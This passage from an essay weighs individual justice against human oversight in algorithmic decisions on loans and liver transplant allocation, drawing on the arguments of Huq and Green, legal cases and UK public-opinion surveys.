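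A more precise argument starts from Immanuel Kant's principle that no one may treat a person merely as a means. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court drew on the related idea of human dignity when it struck down a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances, because the law treated people as objects. A critic of credit scoring could say that a lender also treats an applicant as an object if it refuses him because of other people's payment records and will not listen to him.

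Huq replies that a human decision can be more humiliating than an automated one. A rushed official may judge a person in minutes, dislike them for bad reasons and discuss their failings. Coglianese adds that some people prefer to deal with machines. He cites eBay, where customers who use an automated tool to settle disputes are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute.

This is a good reason not to make everyone face a human decision-maker, but it is not an objection to optional review. An applicant who missed payments while in a psychiatric hospital may not want to discuss it with a bank employee. He need not request a review, while someone else with the same history may be glad to explain.

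People may value being heard even if it doesn't change the result. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler suggests that people are more likely to obey the law after an official gives them a chance to speak, although Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep questioned this evidence in 2017. Huq suspects that a demand for human review may be "little more than an aesthetic preference" when other ways of explaining the decision are available.

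That seems too dismissive, because a hearing gives the lender a chance to find out what it has misunderstood, while an explanation only tells the applicant what the lender thinks. If a reviewer still refuses the loan after considering the applicant's account, he at least knows that he was heard. He has no such assurance if the reviewer cannot change the result or has not read his letter. Being heard can therefore be valuable even when the result stays the same, but only if the hearing could have changed it.

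### Green's case against relying on oversight

Huq argues that a right to a human decision can make outcomes worse. Green's worry is that the promise of human oversight makes bad systems acceptable. His argument also has several steps:

1. Policymakers allow governments to use risky systems on the assumption that people can oversee them.
2. Most of the evidence indicates that people cannot do this reliably.
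3. Requiring oversight therefore makes flawed systems look safe without making them safe.
4. It also shifts blame from the leaders who chose a system to the front-line staff who use it.
5. Governments should therefore stop relying on human oversight as protection.

To support the claim about policymakers, Green surveyed 41 documents from around the world, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Twenty of the documents restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Ten of the 14 concerned controversial risk scores used in US criminal justice and child welfare. Green found the documents through searches and earlier research, so the survey shows that these approaches are widespread but not how common each is worldwide.

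Green's evidence that people oversee systems badly agrees with most of the experiments on routine review. He particularly criticizes how courts and agencies use oversight to reassure the public. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computed risk of reoffending when sentencing, as long as they used their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this contradictory, because a score can improve decisions only if it changes some of them.

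A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows how blame can shift. Police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. A bank would do something similar if it gave an underwriter three and a half minutes per file and then disciplined her for missing a false entry.

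### Making institutions justify the system first

Green proposes that government agencies explain in writing why a system is suitable for a decision before they use it. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the system was. For the rest, the right mix of people and software would depend on how far the agency can trust the system and how much discretion the decision needs.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
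|---|---|---|
| More trustworthy system | Mainly or entirely automated | Mainly or entirely human, with the system's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Less trustworthy system | Mainly or entirely human, with the system's help only if research shows a benefit | Entirely human |

An agency that planned to combine the two would have to test the combination in experiments, preferably first with members of the public and then with its own staff. It could go ahead only if the results suggested that decisions would improve, and it would have to keep monitoring those decisions afterwards. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the written justification. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

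For livers, Green's process would direct attention to the most important choice, which is what the allocation formula should aim for. That choice takes far more discretion than ranking patients by a fixed formula. Patients could object to the aim before the formula was used to offer any livers.

The proposal is harder to apply to private lenders, since no council approves a bank's credit model. Lazcoz and de Hert suggest data protection impact assessments, in which an organisation would have to show, both before introducing a system and while using it, that its reviewers are meaningfully involved. But the organisation writes this assessment itself and usually does not have to publish it, so the check is weaker than the one Green wants for governments.

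### Could better review answer Green?

Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, for example by having reviewers get a supervisor's approval for an override or judge a case before seeing the algorithm's output. He also mentions a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of a risk score's errors.

He doubts that such measures can fully solve the problem, because organisations adopt a system that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one. This argument is convincing when the reviewer has only the file that the system used, but less so when an applicant sends proof that an entry in the file is false.

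Green's point about legitimacy is harder to answer. A reviewer who corrects every false entry makes a system more accurate, but if the system's purpose is unjust, the corrections only make it harder to oppose. Someone therefore has to justify the purpose separately. This is a good argument for adding Green's institutional check, but not for removing the applicant's right to a review. Green does not want systems to run without human oversight either.

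The law can also limit blame-shifting. Under the GDPR, the organisation is responsible for complying and must be able to prove that it does. A bank could still scapegoat an employee internally. An investigator should therefore ask what the employee did, who set her workload and what information she had.

### Does the argument work for organs?

A lender can approve one more loan without refusing another applicant, but a transplant service that gives an organ to one patient cannot give it to the next. If individual justice means that institutions owe each person a judgement on their own circumstances, the patient who would lose the organ is owed one as much as the patient whose doctor requests an exception. A panel that spends an hour on the exception request but knows the other patient only as a place on the list has judged only one patient individually. Huq's point about needier people going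 without also applies much more strongly to organs than to loans.

Some people conclude that strict rules protect patients better than discretion. Their case is most persuasive to people who don't yet know where they will be on the list. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would die under a strict rule. Exceptions would save 8 of them, but 11 others would die because they were passed over. Before joining the list, each person has a 10% chance of dying under the strict rule and a 10.3% chance with exceptions. At that point, everyone would have reason to choose the strict rule, including the 8 people whom exceptions would have saved.

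These numbers are invented, but exceptions could plausibly do more harm than good. Doctors argue for their own patients, and some argue better than others. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) lists inconsistency, cognitive bias and deliberate manipulation as risks of human input. In its example, a committee following a guideline that puts urgency first might mistakenly give more weight to expected survival, while a program set to give urgency 70% of the weight would be less likely to do so. A faulty rule also repeats its mistake in every similar case, which leaves a pattern that statisticians could find and correct, but mistaken exceptions may not.

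The argument depends, though, on how many deaths exceptions prevent and how many they cause. If exceptions saved 11 people and led to eight deaths, the same reasoning would favour them. The argument also assumes that someone will correct a faulty rule promptly, which the long dispute over the UK's liver score gives reason to doubt. And people who already have an illness that the score underestimates can't be expected to reason as if they did not know they had it.

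Strict rules make the most sense for individual offers, when there is little time and the patients who would lose out have nobody to speak for them. It makes less sense to use them to rule out exceptions that a panel grants beforehand, under published criteria and without knowing who the patient is. The woman in fourth place therefore has a good claim to have a person reconsider her priority before a liver arrives, but a much weaker claim to a human decision about each liver.

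### What the public wants

Public opinion matters especially in organ allocation, because people who distrust the system may refuse to donate. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues recruited 200 UK adults through an online platform and excluded 28 who failed attention checks. The remaining 172 answered most questions on seven-point scales.

| View | Share who held it |
|---|---|
| AI is acceptable in medicine | 84.3% |
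| AI is acceptable in liver allocation | 69.2% |
| AI would be more consistent than people | 89% |
| AI would be less biased than people | 82.0% |
| AI would be less likely to consider the nuances of a case | 73.3% |
| AI would dehumanise healthcare | 61.6% |
| A transplant committee should be able to override AI | 87.2% |

Respondents also divided 100 points between five qualities of a decision-maker. Accuracy received the most points, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy. Their answers suggest that most would accept a computed ranking but want a committee that can step in.

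72.7% of respondents disagreed that the use of AI would make them less likely to donate their organs, and 10.5% agreed. According to the study, a 10% fall in donations would be serious, but it is not known whether those who agreed would otherwise have donated.

The sample was small, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and the answers were probably first impressions. The researchers deliberately offered no human alternative when they asked whether AI was acceptable, which may have made the responses more favourable. They cite other studies in which people generally preferred humans to make medical or ethical decisions, and one on kidneys in which opinion was fairly evenly split.

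Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues' 2025 paper reported more answers from the same 172 people. They randomly gave each person one of two scenarios in which one patient was twice as likely as another to lose a new liver. When the prediction concerned the higher-risk patient's immune system, 91.9% would have given the liver to the other patient, compared with 69.8% when it concerned a failure to take medication. The stated accuracy was 90% in both scenarios. Some people apparently object to judging patients on choices they have not yet made, which fits the idea of individual justice.

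In a 2018 study of automated decisions by Binns and colleagues, whose scenarios included loan applications, some participants thought it unfair in principle to base an important decision on past data. In a larger British survey, published in 2023 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 59% of about 4,000 adults said that clear procedures for appealing to a human would make them more comfortable with AI. The survey covered the use of AI to assess the risk that a borrower will not repay, but the question about appeals concerned AI in general.

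Following public preferences can also do harm. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes but stopped using it in 2018 under pressure from residents. The people who then chose where to dig found defective pipes far less often. The liver survey's question about overrides did not mention this kind of harm. If it had stated that another patient would lose the liver, fewer than 87% might have wanted a committee to have the power to override.
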